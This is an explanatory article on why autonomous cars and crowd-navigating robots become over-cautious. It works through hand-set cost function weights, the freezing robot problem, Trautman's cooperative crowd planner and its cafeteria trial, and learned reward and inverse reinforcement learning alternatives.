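# Over-cautious autonomous planners: hand-written cost functions and learned alternatives

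## What is a planner's cost function, and when is a planner too cautious?

An autonomous car or mobile robot uses software called a planner to choose its path and speed for the next few seconds. Most planners generate many candidate trajectories (paths with a time attached to every point), score each with a formula called the cost function, and choose the one with the lowest score. Engineers have traditionally written that formula and the safety rules around it by hand, and vehicles built this way sometimes stop or wait where a person would safely go. This fault is usually called over-caution or conservatism. The main alternative is to learn the formula from data, but this may not remove the excess caution or preserve safety.

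### From sensors to steering

Planning is the third of four steps. Perception turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where those objects will move over the next few seconds. The planner then picks a trajectory, and a control module converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

*Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Sadat, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner of this type from Uber's self-driving unit. The planner receives the route, the map, the car's own state and a list of detected objects, each with several possible future trajectories and their probabilities. It first compares coarse trajectories for each manoeuvre that traffic rules permit at that spot (keep the lane, change left, change right). It then smooths the one with the lowest cost into a detailed trajectory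 covering ten seconds. The planner repeats these steps as new sensor readings arrive.

Errors in earlier modules affect the planner. If the prediction module wrongly places a pedestrian in the road two seconds from now, the planner scores every trajectory as if she will be there, and even a sensible cost function will make the car stop unnecessarily.

### Terms, weights and constraints

The usual cost function is a weighted sum. For a trajectory τ,

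f(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + … + wₙcₙ(τ)

Each term c measures one undesirable property of the trajectory, such as delay, closeness to other road users, discomfort or straying from the lane. Each weight w sets how much that property counts relative to the others.

*Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) gives compact versions of the standard cost terms for motorway driving. Discomfort is the average size of the acceleration and of the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), both along the road and across it. The efficiency term is the car's present speed minus its average speed over the trajectory, so slowing down raises the cost and speeding up lowers it. The safety term applies a decaying exponential to the squared distances to each nearby vehicle at every moment, giving 1 at zero distance and approaching zero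 as the gap widens.

The cost function in Uber's planner has 30 terms, and their design shows how much caution an engineer can build in before anyone sets a weight. When a pedestrian is likely to enter the lane, the planner places an imaginary stop line ahead of her and penalises any trajectory that crosses it. Sadat and colleagues chose this over a plain distance penalty, which would let the car steer around her. The penalty for coming too close to an obstacle grows with the car's own speed, so a stationary car is not penalised when somebody else moves in close. That is reasonable, but it also favours standing still, so other terms, chiefly a reward for distance travelled, have to encourage the car to move. Sadat and colleagues note that assigning every vehicle to a lane and keeping a full gap behind it would be too conservative and make it hard to edge past an object that sticks partly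 into the lane, so the term for following distance counts a vehicle less the further it sits to one side.

A hard constraint rules out a trajectory however well it scores otherwise. In the Uber planner, these constraints are mostly physical limits on acceleration and steering. Other designers also treat collision avoidance as a constraint. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 works, describes planners with a "chance constraint", which admits a trajectory only if its estimated probability of collision stays below a set threshold. The survey reports that such formulations trade safety against conservatism and computing time, most of all in crowds. A large enough penalty for delay can outweigh any other weighted penalty, but it cannot override a constraint. If the constraints rule out every way forward, the robot stays where it is, which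 is known as the freezing robot problem.

### A van in the lane

Suppose a stopped van blocks the lane and the planner has three candidate plans. Its cost function has only two terms, delay and intrusion on other people's space, both measured in arbitrary units. An engineer has set the weight on delay to 1 and the weight on intrusion to 10.

| Candidate | Delay | Intrusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
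| Wait behind the van | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pass slowly | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Pass fast | 1 | 3 | 31 |

Waiting has the lowest cost, so the car waits. If the van's driver has gone to lunch, each new round of planning produces the same three costs, and the car keeps waiting until the van leaves or somebody intervenes.

Only the ratio of the weights matters, because doubling both doubles every cost and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. With the weight on delay held at 1, passing slowly has a lower cost than waiting when the weight on intrusion, w, is below 7 (3 + w < 10). When w is below 1, passing fast has the lowest cost. The car therefore passes the van slowly over a fairly wide range of intrusion weights, from 1 to 7, but the engineer's weight of 10 is above that range.

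Suppose the engineer lowers the weight to 5. The costs become 10, 8 and 16, and the car passes slowly. It can still get stuck for reasons unrelated to the weights. If the prediction module wrongly forecasts that an oncoming cyclist will swerve, the intrusion of the slow pass might rise from 1 to 2, which raises its cost to 13, and the car waits again. A safety rule against crossing the centre line would exclude both ways of passing before the planner scores them, so changing the weights would not help. An observer would see the same car waiting behind a van in every case, but an excessive weight calls for a change to the cost function, a wrong forecast for better prediction, and a restrictive rule for a different rule.

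### Measuring caution and safety

A planner is over-cautious when it gives up progress without a matching gain in safety. The table can't show whether the waiting car is over-cautious, because intrusion is only the engineer's stand-in for danger. That has to be judged by outcomes measured outside the cost function. If the opposite lane is empty and visible for two hundred metres, waiting adds seven units of delay and makes the car almost no safer. If the road bends out of sight just beyond the van, the same wait may be good driving.

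The simplest measure of progress is the time a vehicle takes to reach its goal. A more specific measure is how often, and for how long, the vehicle stalls when a safe way forward exists. At junctions and merges, researchers can count the gaps in traffic that the planner refuses and compare them with the gaps that human drivers accept. Hard-braking counts are also useful, but they do not distinguish sudden stops caused by false alarms from those caused by real near misses.

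Collisions are the obvious measure of safety, but they are rare enough that a dangerous planner can drive a long way without one. Researchers therefore also measure time to collision, which is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind a van and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. Safety and journey time mean little on their own, because a planner can avoid driving into anyone by never leaving its parking space, or shorten its journeys by forcing its way through every gap until it crashes.

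### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Whether these measures can detect over-caution depends on how the planner is tested. In an open-loop test, the planner produces a plan for a recorded scene, and the tester compares that plan with what the human driver did. The plan has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle, simulated or real, carries out the plan, and the next scene follows from it.

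Sadat and colleagues tested their planner in open loop, comparing its plans with recorded human driving. Over the first three seconds, the trajectories of their best version were on average 1.50 metres from the human ones, against 2.19 metres for a simpler planner. On a second, harder set of 5,500 scenarios, 0.8% of its plans would have overlapped with another object within three seconds, against 3.2% for the simpler planner. These are real improvements, but they are weak evidence about caution. The distance measure doesn't distinguish a plan that stops two metres short of the human's position from one that overshoots it by two metres. Each scenario also starts from the recording, whatever the planner did in the previous one, so a planner that would have sat behind the van for ten minutes is only marked as a few metres off in one scenario.

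Open-loop tests also measure safety poorly, because the people in a recording cannot react. If the planner brakes where the human did not, the recorded car behind may drive straight through the planner's car. The Uber team therefore also reported the overlap figure without vehicles more than 25 metres behind, assuming that their drivers would react.

A closed-loop test can show the stall and how long it lasts. But when the other road users are simulated, the result depends on how willingly they give way. A pushy planner will seem safe if they always yield, and a planner that refuses most gaps may be right to do so if they never yield.

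### Too cautious by whose standard?

"Where a person would safely go" depends on the person. Planners are most often compared with human drivers, but data sets differ in which drivers they include. For their comparison, Sadat and colleagues used recordings of drivers who had been told to drive smoothly and carefully and to obey every traffic rule, while Xu and colleagues used ordinary traffic on Beijing motorways. A planner that matches the first group could well seem too cautious compared with the second.

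A planner's caution can also be judged against what passengers want, which differs from how the same people drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course of 14 tasks, such as merging, changing lanes behind a slowing car and turning at lights. On a later day they returned as passengers and rode through some of those tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers did not tell them that their own driving was included, and changed the scenery and smoothed the motorway driving so that they would not recognise it. They gave each style a "defensiveness score" based on features such as the distance to the car ahead, how early the driver braked and the speed in turns.

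The students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, though most believed they were choosing their own. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they took to be theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual driving. The difference between preferred and actual style was significant in two of the four tasks. In one of the others, where several students had left very large gaps, the average choice was *less* defensive than their own driving, and one of them remarked while watching a replay of their own driving that the car was leaving a lot of room. The study had fifteen students choose among four styles in front of a projection screen, with no sensation of movement, which is enough to show that people may want a car to drive differently from how they drive, but not to determine how cautious it should be.

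Later simulator studies mostly had similar results. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, tested driving styles on rural roads in a moving simulator. Of the 42 participants, 32 finished and the rest became motion-sick. A passive style, which cut corners less and kept further from oncoming traffic, earned an average satisfaction score of 8.3, compared with 7.0 for a replay of the participant's own driving and 5.7 for a sporty style. In Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and Romano (2022), *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, 24 participants instead rated the replay of their own drive above three other styles, although the difference was statistically significant only for the fast one. Participants in both studies disliked a fast or sporty automated car, but it is not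 settled whether people want a car that drives more carefully than they do.

In the most recent of these experiments, *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 participants drove a simulated motorway and then adjusted an automated car's driving style until it suited them. The automated car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, with larger following distances and a more central position in the lane. Some of the difference may come from the automated system, since participants could not adjust its lane position. Everyone also drove manually first, so a change of mood or growing familiarity could account for part of the shift.

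All four experiments concern speed, distance and position while the car is moving, and a preference for larger gaps is weak evidence of how long a passenger will tolerate waiting behind a van. Interviews with paying customers are more relevant. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people, aged 19 to 29, who had used driverless taxis in Chinese cities. Over-cautious driving was part of one of their most prominent complaints, that the service lacked flexibility. Yet some users felt safer than with a human driver because the car was cautious and obeyed the law. So few interviews cannot show how common either view is, but they suggest that people may want wide margins and still resent a car that waits too long to proceed.

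Passengers also want different things from a ride. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a controller on invented passengers. One scores a ride by speed alone, and another also subtracts penalties for acceleration and motion sickness, so no single set of weights will be ideal for both. The car's behavior also affects people outside it. One expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) advised against unnecessary yielding where it would confuse or unsettle passengers, but still wanted the vehicle to stay attentive to other road users.

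The choice of standard matters even more once engineers stop setting the weights by hand, because a learned objective (the cost or reward function that a planner optimises) takes its standard from its training material. Imitation learning trains a planner to reproduce recorded human driving. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the cost function that would make observed human behaviour the sensible choice. Both start from how people drive, which Basu and colleagues found is not quite how they want to be driven. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the planner by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. Someone still has to supply that function. Preference learning captures how people want to be driven more directly, by asking them to compare trajectories and fitting an objective to their choices.

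## Why does a robot freeze in a crowd it could walk through?

People cross a packed canteen without waiting for a clear path all the way across. A robot there may stop, or creep round the edge of the room, even when its cost function is reasonable. In 2010, Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause traced this "freezing robot problem" to the way planners predict people's movements. Planners usually forecast each person's path as if the robot were not there. Trautman's 2013 Caltech doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, works out the argument mathematically and tests it among lunchtime diners.

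### The expected cost of a path

A robot cannot know where people will go, so its planner averages the cost of each trajectory over the possible futures. Write r for the robot's trajectory, x₁ to xₙ for the trajectories of n people, and z for everything the sensors have recorded so far. The expected cost of r is

J(r) = ∫ c(r, x₁, …, xₙ) p(x₁, …, xₙ | z) dx₁ … dxₙ

Here c is the length of the robot's path plus a penalty for each collision, and p is the predicted probability of each combination of human trajectories. A path through places where people are likely to be has a high J.

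Ideally the planner would choose a policy, which is a rule for how to respond to anything the robot might observe on the way. That would require searching every possible sequence of observations, which is intractable for a crowd. Planners therefore use a shortcut called receding-horizon control. They find the one fixed path with the lowest J, carry out its first step, take in the new observations and start again. This lets the robot respond to people as it moves, but each time the planner scores a path, it assumes the robot will follow that path to the end with no further information.

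### A gap closed by uncertainty

Suppose two people are walking side by side and will stay 4 metres apart. The planner forecasts each person's position separately, with a standard deviation that is 0.1 metres now and grows by 0.3 metres for every second ahead. It keeps the robot out of a disc around each forecast position. The disc's radius is two standard deviations, so it should contain the person about 86% of the time.

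| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation (m) | Radius of each disc (m) | Gap between the discs (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | none (they overlap by 1.2) |

If the robot needs four seconds to reach the gap, the planner predicts that the gap will be closed by then. Replanning helps only if the robot gets closer in the meantime. A robot that waits for a forecast showing a clear path is still four seconds away when it replans, and its four-second forecast is no better than before.

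The overlapping discs also exaggerate the danger. If we treat the people as points and count only sideways errors, there is about a 3% chance that they end up less than 0.6 metres apart, too close for a robot of that width. If the robot had to commit now to the exact midpoint, the chance of somebody blocking it would be about 11%, because it could not steer towards whichever part of the gap was free. Some of the caution therefore comes from scoring fixed paths, and some from drawing a generous disc around each person.

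Before Trautman and Krause, most research on the problem tried to shrink this uncertainty. Some groups built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Noel Du Toit and Joel Burdick held the forecast uncertainty constant at the level of the sensor's error, reasoning that the robot would replan long before a distant forecast mattered. In the example, the standard deviation would stay at 0.1 metres and the gap at 3.6 metres however far ahead the robot planned. Trautman accepts that this works when the crowd is sparse enough.

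### A gap that is too narrow even with perfect prediction

Now remove the uncertainty altogether. The planner knows exactly where everybody will walk, so the average over futures reduces to a single term, the cost of r given those known trajectories:

J(r) = c(r, x₁, …, xₙ)

Each extra person raises the cost of some paths and lowers the cost of none, so the lowest available cost cannot fall. Because the floor area is fixed, people's trajectories cover more of the free space as the crowd grows. Trautman concludes that the minimum of the cost function J grows without bound as the number of people, n, increases.

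In a corridor 3.1 metres wide, three people can be enough to block a robot 0.6 metres wide. Suppose people half a metre wide are walking towards the robot in an evenly spaced row. One person leaves a gap of 1.3 metres on each side. Two people leave three gaps of 0.7 metres, which the robot can just fit through. Three people leave four gaps of 0.4 metres, which are too narrow. A better forecast wouldn't help, because the forecast is already perfect. Yet a person walking towards the same row would probably get through, because the people on either side of the chosen gap would each move over a little, and the robot needs each of them to move only 10 centimetres.

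Putting the uncertainty back raises the cost on average, because the planner must choose one path for all possible futures instead of the best path for each. The lowest average cost of any single path is therefore never less than the average of the lowest costs for each future. Uncertainty could still lower the cost in a particular case, since a row of people who might block the corridor is better than a row who certainly will.

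The robot freezes when standing still or taking a long detour has the lowest cost, or when a limit on collision probability rules out every way forward. A high minimum cost does not stop the robot by itself, because the planner still picks the option with the lowest cost.

The "perfect" forecast is correct only for a corridor without a robot in it. Once the robot moves forward, people respond, so their paths depend on the robot's. Trautman found this behaviour in overhead video of a university doorway in Zurich, where people walking shoulder to shoulder spread out to let someone through from the other direction. He also cites earlier research showing that robots programmed to avoid one another jointly could be guaranteed not to collide and were much more efficient.

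### Forecasting the robot and the crowd together

One remedy is to predict how the crowd will move given the robot's path, assuming that people will make way for whatever the robot does. Trautman rejects this because it treats the robot as fully controlling the crowd. In the corridor, such a planner could send the robot straight at the middle person on the prediction that a gap will open. He argues that this would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His objection applies to models in which people always yield. A forecast conditional on the robot's path could also allow for people who don't, though he does not develop that version.

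He instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts everybody's movements together. The method is called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole smooth curves, in this case trajectories. Each person has one, with settings fitted to recorded walking tracks, and so does the robot. If the planner knows where somebody is heading, it treats the destination as an observation of the last point on the curve. The separate distributions are then multiplied together with an interaction term, ψ:

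p(r, x₁, …, xₙ | z) = (1/Z) ψ(r, x₁, …, xₙ) p(r | z) p(x₁ | z) … p(xₙ | z)

Z only scales the total probability to 1. The interaction term is a product of factors, one for every pair in the crowd (the robot included) at every time step:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two at that moment. The parameter h sets how far the repulsion reaches, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two bodies are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h, 0.87 at 2h and 0.99 at 3h. Because the factors multiply, spending ten time steps at distance h makes a set of trajectories about ten thousand times less probable. Close passes become improbable, but the formula never forbids them outright.

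To choose a path, the planner draws many sets of trajectories at random from the separate distributions, weights each set by ψ and looks for the most probable one. The robot takes the first step of its own trajectory in that set, and the planner then repeats the calculation with new observations.

This can be rewritten as a cost function of the kind described earlier. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

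cost = −log ψ − log p(r | z) − log p(x₁ | z) − … − log p(xₙ | z)

The first term penalises closeness. Each of the others penalises the robot or a person for departing from the trajectory that would be most likely if they were alone. The planner now minimises over the people's trajectories as well as the robot's, so it can find solutions in which everyone moves a little. A steady sidestep of 0.2 metres adds ½ × (0.2/0.3)², or about 0.22, to the cost if the sideways uncertainty of a person's path is 0.3 metres, and 2 if the uncertainty is 0.1 metres.

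Uncertainty therefore lowers the penalty for sidesteps here, whereas in the 4-metre gap it made the planner more cautious. In later work, Trautman calls this uncertainty a person's "flexibility", or willingness to compromise. But a person may also be hard to predict because the cameras are tracking them badly, and the formula uses one number for both causes.

The planner has some protection against people who do not cooperate. It initially assumes that a person will make room for the robot. If the person keeps walking straight ahead as the robot approaches, new observations increasingly outweigh that assumption, and the planner steers the robot around the person. Trautman reports seeing this in the cafeteria.

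Before building the robot, he tested the method on ten encounters from the Zurich video. The planner received a real pedestrian's start and goal and had to find a path through the recorded crowd. On average, the cooperative planner's paths were about 2% shorter than the pedestrian's. A planner without the cooperation model took paths about 6% longer than the pedestrian's and usually went around the outside of the group. A 6% detour is far from freezing. The people in the video had also already made room for the pedestrian the planner replaced, so a proper test needed people who could react to the robot.

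### The cafeteria trial

The trial took place in a Caltech dining hall, in an area of about 20 square metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. The robot, a wheeled platform with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second, had to travel 6 metres through whoever was there. The team gave it a rough human shape, a tablet for a face and a sun hat because diners had overlooked an earlier, smaller version. Ceiling cameras tracked people, and to replan about ten times a second, the planner considered only the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

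Trautman, Ma and colleagues report 488 runs, collected over about three months, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. They compared four planners, with human remote control as a benchmark. Two used interacting Gaussian processes. The basic version assumed one known destination for each person, while the "multi-goal" version allowed for several, such as the pizza counter followed by the soda fountain. The third, a non-cooperative planner, had the same multi-goal forecasts but assumed that nobody would react to the robot. The fourth, a reactive planner, moved only in a straight line and chose the highest speed that seemed safe over the next half second.

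| Method | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative planner | 126 | 63% |
| Basic cooperative planner | 89 | 28% |
| Multi-goal cooperative planner | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive planner | 80 | none, by design |
| Human remote control | 85 | none, by definition |

The "unsafe" percentages count stops made by an operator, not cases where the robot hit somebody. The operator followed the robot and pressed an emergency stop if it came within a metre of a person or a wall and nothing seemed to be happening to prevent a collision. The percentages therefore depend on the operator's judgement of what was about to happen.

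The non-cooperative planner failed because it was too cautious. It found no safe path through the middle of the room, so it sent the robot along the walls, which the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting. The cooperative planners kept the robot nearer the centre, where people made way for it. The cautious route was more dangerous partly because of the room. In an open square, the same planner might have made a long but harmless detour.

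The reactive planner froze in crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre, making no progress even though the researchers had tuned its risk threshold to be as aggressive as they safely could. When a run began in a dense crowd, the robot barely moved until enough people had left.

The non-cooperative planner mostly succeeded when diners happened to leave an opening, so its successful runs were reasonably quick. The journey times of those runs alone would not show that the planner froze in others.

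The raw percentages overstate the benefit of cooperation because the planners did not face equally dense crowds. The basic cooperative planner made 32 of its 89 runs in the sparsest conditions, where no planner failed, compared with 11 of 126 for the non-cooperative planner. Trautman's thesis gives the counts at each density. As a rough correction, if the cooperative planners had faced the same mix of crowds as the non-cooperative planner and failed at their own observed rates at each density, about 42% of the basic version's runs and 32% of the multi-goal version's would have been unsafe, compared with 63% for the non-cooperative planner. By this estimate, cooperation cut the failure rate by half at best, compared with two-thirds in the raw figures.

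The advantage also disappeared in the densest crowds. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, where people are nearly shoulder to shoulder, every planner regularly failed, and the multi-goal version was unsafe in all five of its runs. The paper claims that this planner performed comparably with human operators at densities near 1 person per square metre, but that can only apply to travel time in the runs it finished. The human operators also found such crowds extremely difficult, but they got through without an emergency stop.

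Trautman was the safety operator in every run, so the person who judged what was unsafe had designed the planners and knew which one was running. He tried to behave the same way each time and acknowledges that his presence within a few metres of the robot probably influenced the crowd. Signs at the doors also told diners to expect a robot. The trial is still unusually informative for this field because it included hundreds of unscripted encounters, but it took place in one room with one slow robot.

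Some of the difference between the multi-goal and reactive planners may also be due to the robot's turning. When a collision was imminent, the multi-goal planner stopped the robot's forward motion but kept turning it towards each new path it considered. One diner noticed and kept stepping in front of it, producing what the researchers called the "robot dance". The reactive planner stopped the robot completely. People can make room for a robot only if they can see that it is trying to pass, and a motionless robot gives them little idea whether it is waiting for them or switched off.

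### The cost function stayed hand-written

It would be easy to take the cafeteria result as evidence against hand-written cost functions, but the interaction term was itself hand-written. Trautman chose its shape, set h to the closest distance at which he had observed two pedestrians pass, and picked α from between 0.9 and 0.99. The non-cooperative planner used the same term. It chose the robot's trajectory by maximising

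ψ(r, m₁, …, mₙ) p(r | z)

where m₁ to mₙ are the most likely trajectories of the people, each forecast separately and then held fixed. The cooperative planners let those trajectories change along with the robot's. Both kinds of planner therefore put the same price on closeness, and the improvement came from a different prediction of how people would move.

The comparison also gives some evidence against the older idea that better forecasts of individuals would be enough. The non-cooperative planner used only the single most likely trajectory for each person, so growing uncertainty could not block the gaps between people. Its forecasts were also more detailed than the basic cooperative planner's, because they allowed for several destinations. It was still unsafe more often, even after the correction for density. This fits the example of the 0.4-metre gap in the corridor, where the planner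 had to predict that people would move over.

None of this shows that the hand-set values were good. Trautman did not report what happened in the cafeteria with other values of h and α, and a learned interaction term might have done better. Trautman and Patel later argued against such tuned constants in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (2020). They argued that the separate forecasts already include each person's flexibility, and that a constant such as h changes it without any evidence about that person. Their newer planner calculates the interaction strength from the means and uncertainties of the forecasts, so it has no h or α to set, although people still designed the formula.

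### A deep learning policy in a recorded crowd

By 2020 many researchers had turned to reinforcement learning (RL) for the same problem. An RL policy trained in a simulated crowd doesn't need an explicit forecast of where people will go. Trautman and Patel compared their planner with such a policy, socially aware reinforcement learning (SARL), which they considered the best available. SARL accounts for how people affect both one another and the robot.

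The tests used the most congested part of the same kind of Zurich footage. The researchers removed one pedestrian from the recording, gave the planner that person's start and goal, and measured how close it came to anyone else. They counted a run as unsafe if the planner came closer than 0.21 metres, the smallest distance between any two people passing each other in the data. They also compared the length of each path with the removed pedestrian's. The table covers 181 runs of about 10 metres each. "Dynamic window" is a widely used planner that scores the speeds and turns the robot could take in the next moment.

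| Planner | Unsafe runs | Paths over 1.25 times the human's length | Longest path relative to the human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, full optimisation | 5% | 1% | 1.3 |
| Cooperative, random search | 17% | 62% | 3.9 |
| Dynamic window | 24% | 48% | 4.1 |
| SARL | 17% | 1% | 1.5 |

SARL was not over-cautious by this measure. It took slightly shorter paths than the pedestrians, an average of 8.3 metres compared with 8.7, but passed much closer to people. In another 61 runs that followed a pedestrian's whole route, 25% of SARL's runs were unsafe, compared with 8% for the cooperative planner and 5% for the pedestrians.

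The planners in the two cooperative rows used the same model of how people interact and the same formula for scoring the result. One improved its candidate trajectories step by step, while the other drew 100,000 sets at random and kept the best. The random search rarely found the solutions in which everybody moves a little, so it sent the robot on long detours. A robot can therefore freeze even with a good cost function and a forecast that allows for cooperation, if its planner fails to find the safe path that both permit.

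Trautman and Patel also tried to improve SARL by retraining it in four other simulated crowds, but none of the new versions was as good as the original. The original was trained with five people in a circle with a radius of 4 metres. After retraining with ten people in the same circle, SARL took paths more than 1.25 times as long as the pedestrian's in 10% of runs. Training with 15 people in a 3-by-10-metre corridor raised this to 71%, and the worst path was almost 24 times as long as the pedestrian's. When the 15 people had random starting points and goals, the figure was 18%. Training with only five people in the corridor had the opposite effect, and 21% of that policy's runs were unsafe.

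A learned policy can freeze too, and how cautious it becomes depends heavily on the simulated crowd it trained with. The engineer no longer has to choose h, but still has to decide how many simulated people to put in the corridor and how readily they give way. The reward is usually hand-written as well, and Trautman and Patel suggest that a different one might have made SARL safer.

This comparison is not conclusive evidence about RL. The researchers were testing their own method against somebody else's, and they discarded 112 of the 293 short runs and 89 of the 150 long ones, citing calibration. The crowd was also a recording of people who had made room for the removed pedestrian. This favours a planner that follows a similar route, since the recorded people could not step aside for one that went elsewhere. SARL had learned among simulated people who did react, so part of its 17% may be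 close passes that real pedestrians would have prevented.

Simulated crowds can also make a planner look safer than it is. SARL had no collisions in its developers' own simulations. The random-search version of Trautman and Patel's planner never collided in a popular crowd simulator either, but it was unsafe in 17% of the recorded runs. Trautman and Patel attribute the difference to simulated people who give way too easily. The recorded tests averaged about 0.2 people per square metre around the robot, far below the density at which the cafeteria planners began to fail consistently. Neither SARL nor the new cooperative planner was tested with live pedestrians in this study.

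### Rewards designed to prevent freezing

Researchers have since tried to correct over-caution in RL policies directly. In their 2026 survey, Shen and colleagues describe one group of methods that predicts where a robot is likely to get stuck. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues (2020) forecast pedestrians' movements and mark a "potential freezing zone", then adjust the RL policy's chosen velocity to keep the robot out of it. Du and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to several robots sharing a building. The robots exchange their expected arrival times at each hallway, and a congestion forecast helps decide when each should enter. These methods try to keep robots out of dense crowds, but largely leave their behaviour inside one unchanged. They help when there is another route, but not when the only corridor to the robot's goal is crowded.

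Other methods change the reward. A policy trained with a simple collision penalty can learn to avoid everybody by a wide margin, whether they are rushing towards the robot or standing still. Zhu and colleagues (2023) make the penalty depend on people's speed and direction as well as their distance, so the robot can pass closer to somebody moving slowly. Xie and Dames (2023) reward progress towards the goal and velocities that would not lead to a collision if everybody kept their present course. Yang and colleagues replace a hard collision penalty during training with a softer one based on the predicted probability of a collision. Like lowering the weight on intrusion in the van example, this risks making the robot not cautious enough.

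In all three, people redesigned the objective by hand and used RL to find behaviour that scores well on it. If these methods reduce freezing, that is evidence for better-designed rewards but not much evidence about whether learning the reward itself would help. The survey also makes it hard to judge how much they reduce freezing, because it compares the methods qualitatively and gives no common figures for stalls or collisions. Shen and colleagues warn that the methods still depend on reliable prediction and a suitable balance between risk and progress. A reward based on the probability of a collision will still discourage a robot from entering the 0.4-metre gap if the robot predicts that nobody will move.

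### Learning the cost from pedestrians

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) comes closer to a test of learned costs, because it infers the objective from how people walk. Several IRL methods existed before the cafeteria trial. One, by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, learned how people moved through an office and then planned robot paths that would disturb them as little as possible. It assumed that people would carry on as before, so it left out the cooperation that Trautman considers essential. Another, by Peter Henry and colleagues, learned from simulated pedestrians and reproduced the simulator's behaviour, but that result applies to real crowds only as far as the simulator resembles them.

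Markus Kuderer and colleagues (2012) combined a learned cost with cooperative prediction. They extended the interaction term from Trautman and Krause's work and learned its weight from recordings of people. In principle, this could show whether a learned weight makes a robot less cautious than a hand-set one when both planners expect people to cooperate. But their laboratory experiment involved one robot and one person following a script. The method had to consider the different ways everybody could pass everybody else, on the left or right, and the number of combinations grows too quickly for a dense crowd. For that reason, Trautman and colleagues did not run it in the cafeteria, although they regarded it as one of the two most compelling alternatives to their own planner.

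More recent work needs less human data. Shen and colleagues' survey describes a method by Kathuria and colleagues that learns a map of rewards from only a few expert demonstrations. The method uses the shape of the surroundings, the recent movements of the robot and the people, and the robot's goal to plan a path, which a conventional controller then follows. The aim is for the robot to learn to yield and avoid deadlock from the demonstrations, without hand-written rules. The survey reports no results comparing the learned map with a hand-written cost given the same forecasts. The cafeteria trial and the 2020 comparison did not test this either, because neither included an IRL planner.

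## Do hand-set weights always make a planner too cautious?

Poor predictions accounted for most of the freezing in the cafeteria, but hand-set weights can also stall a vehicle whose forecasts are good. In the van example, with a weight of 1 on delay, the car waits whenever the total weight on intrusion exceeds 7. Several smaller weights can add up to more than 7 even if an engineer sets none of them that high.

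### Counting one danger twice

Suppose the cost function measures intrusion with two terms, one penalising small clearance (the distance to whatever the car is passing) and the other a short time to collision. The engineer gives each a weight of 4. With either term alone, the slow pass costs 3 + 4 = 7, less than the 10 for waiting. With both, it costs 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, so the car waits. The engineer didn't choose the combined weight of 8, and each term would have looked fine if tested alone.

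Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list this fault among common errors in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calling it "redundant attributes". In their example, a reward function penalises both collisions and repair costs, so it counts the same dent twice. Both terms are still needed, because the collision penalty also covers injuries to people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the terms until each outcome is counted only once.

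Correcting for overlap is harder with clearance and time to collision, which overlap only in some situations. A car driving parallel to a row of parked vehicles has little clearance, but it isn't closing on any of them. If the engineer halves both weights to correct for the overlap, the planner's penalty is too small wherever only one term applies. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend combining a penalty for collisions with a continuous penalty for risky driving. This makes sense, since a collision penalty alone doesn't distinguish a near miss from passing at a safe distance, but whoever sets the two weights has to consider their sum.

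### Margins around obstacles

Many robot planners treat the robot as a single point and compensate by enlarging, or "inflating", every obstacle by the robot's radius. Engineers often add a safety margin on top. If a robot is 0.6 metres wide and a doorway is 0.9 metres wide, inflating both sides of the doorway by 0.3 metres leaves a strip 0.3 metres wide for the robot's centre. Another 0.15 metres of margin on each side removes the strip, and the planner treats the doorway as a wall. Raising the weight on delay won't make the planner use the doorway, because the margin acts as a hard constraint.

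*Safe Gap-based Planning in Dynamic Settings* (2025) lets the user adjust this margin by multiplying the robot's radius by a ratio of 1 or more, depending on how conservative the robot should be. With a ratio of 1.5, the planner would find no way through the doorway.

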